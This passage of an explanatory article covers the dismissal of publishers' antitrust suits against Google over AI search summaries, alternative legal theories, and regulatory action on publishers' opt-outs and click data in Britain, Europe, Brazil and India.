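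Google's defence in court is hard to reconcile with the tone of its public statements, though the two don't strictly contradict each other. Nick Fox has said that Google works with publishers mainly by sending them clicks, while Google's lawyers argued that it never promised any. Mehta decided, roughly, that a company can do something valuable for years without being obliged to. For publishers, this means Google has made no commitment to keep sending the billions of clicks, and could send half as many next year without breaking any agreement.

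### What the judge said about traffic

Mehta made no finding on whether the summaries had reduced visits to Chegg's or Penske's sites. Google had asked him to dismiss the cases before trial. At that stage an American judge assumes that the plausible facts in a complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so Mehta could have accepted all the claims about lost clicks and still ruled for Google.

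The judge's remarks suggest that he took the losses seriously. Rao's *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (2026) reports that he was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in" but thought it was a matter for Congress or regulators. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) adds that he acknowledged the financial pressure on online publishers. These remarks were not findings of fact, so publishers can't cite the ruling as proof of harm, nor can Google cite it as proof that traffic is healthy.

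Some coverage went further than the ruling. Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, wrote that Mehta had said antitrust laws don't apply to AI overviews of news stories. The quoted passages better support Singh's narrower reading, which is that Mehta rejected the theories these companies put forward and that a different theory might still succeed.

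### The Arkansas newspapers

Mehta had dismissed a similar case in March 2026, brought by Helena World Chronicle, a small Arkansas newspaper company, and Emmerich Newspapers. Bagley, the Arkansas publisher, told the Courier-Herald (*Publishers lose Google case, for now*) that he runs three papers with two part-time staff and some freelancers. He also teaches history and is athletic director at the local community college.

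The newspapers called Google's conduct tying. Mehta replied that it looked more like a "sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another", Press Gazette reported. Chegg and Penske had pleaded almost exactly that theory, known as reciprocal dealing. In May they asked Mehta for oral argument because their claims differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026). Both claims failed, though for different reasons. The conduct the newspapers described was too much like reciprocal dealing to be tying, while Chegg and Penske did not describe the agreement that reciprocal dealing requires.

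Mehta made fair criticisms of some traffic figures in the newspapers' case, but those figures measured market share, not visits lost to AI summaries. The newspapers wanted to show that Google dominates online news. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out News Publishers' Monopoly Claims Against Google* reports that he objected to their method because it counted someone watching an old music video on YouTube as a visitor to online news. Their chart also left out visits through news apps such as those of CNN and The New York Times, so he called the resulting shares "unreliable".

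He also wrote that the harm to publishers "may very well be" a result of stifled competition in search, but he found that the newspapers lacked standing, the legal right to sue over that harm. He ruled that their challenges to Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind were "10 to 20 years too late", according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*.

### Whether another case could do better

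Bagley said in March that his group might appeal. Chegg and Penske could also appeal, but as of early December 2026 neither appears to have announced plans to do so.

Singh thinks the government should bring the next case and treat Google as a monopsonist, a buyer so powerful that sellers have to accept its price. On this view, Google acquires articles for two separate purposes, to list them in search and to train and support its AI, and uses its hold over search to get articles for AI without paying.

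The research on clicks could matter much more in such a case. If visits are the price that Google pays for articles, then a summary that removes 40% of the clicks on a search is close to a price cut, and economists could estimate its size. Google would presumably answer that visits can't be a price because it never promised them. Its opt-out weakens the theory too. Singh wrote in October that publishers must let Google use their content for AI if they want to appear in search, but that had not been true since the opt-out reached every site on 31 August. A government lawyer would have to rely on the years before then, or show that opting out is not a real choice.

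Whether Google's use of articles infringes copyright also remains open. Abu-Fadel points out that Mehta did not decide the question. American courts weighing a fair-use defence consider the effect on the market for the original work, so evidence of displaced clicks could be relevant in a copyright case in a way that it wasn't in Mehta's court.

### Britain's conduct requirement

Since 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to give a very powerful technology company "strategic market status" and then set rules for how it behaves, without having to prove that the company broke any law. The CMA gave Google that status in general search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, in October 2025.

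Its concern was that publishers had a weak bargaining position. More than 90% of British searches go through Google, so few publishers could credibly threaten to withhold their pages. At the New York conference in September 2025, Neil Vogel of People Inc. described the same problem in the United States. Vogel said that when publishers blocked other AI companies' crawlers, those companies called to discuss a deal, but Google did not. Vogel has an obvious interest in the matter, but the account fits the deals the companies made. Other AI developers had signed licences with publishers, while Google had signed only a few.

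In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews while staying in search, and that Google should credit them properly in its AI results. The requirement also obliged Google to give British publishers their click data by 3 December, which Google did.

Mehta had treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to act, whereas the CMA made Google produce some. This is largely because a judge can only use what the parties bring to court, while a regulator can demand information and write rules for the future. The publisher DMG Media had also sent the CMA the Daily Mail's click rates, and the Professional Publishers Association had sent its example of the car publisher.

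The argument for letting publishers refuse doesn't depend on how many clicks they lose, so the requirement isn't official confirmation of their figures. A newspaper whose traffic held steady would still be in a weak position if it had to hand over its articles for any purpose Google chose.

The requirement applies only in Britain, but Google has extended the control and the click data to the rest of the world. American publishers therefore got the opt-out about a year after Mehta refused it to them, and a month before he dismissed Chegg's and Penske's cases. Radsch argues that letting publishers opt out one at a time will do little to reverse the damage.

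### Inquiries in Europe, Brazil and India

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content in its AI answers without paying them fairly or giving them a realistic way to refuse. The new opt-out partly addresses the concern about refusal but doesn't address payment. Brazil's competition authority is investigating what Google pays publishers, and India's is also looking at Google's AI search.

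Radsch urged all three in November 2026 to use Agarwal and Sen's experiment. It would give them much firmer evidence than the surveys and single-publisher examples of 2025, though it has no separate figure for news. The Commission can demand internal data from a company under investigation, so it could ask Google for the breakdown of clicks to news sites, which the company has never published. That would settle much of the argument. None of the three inquiries appears to have produced such a figure so far.
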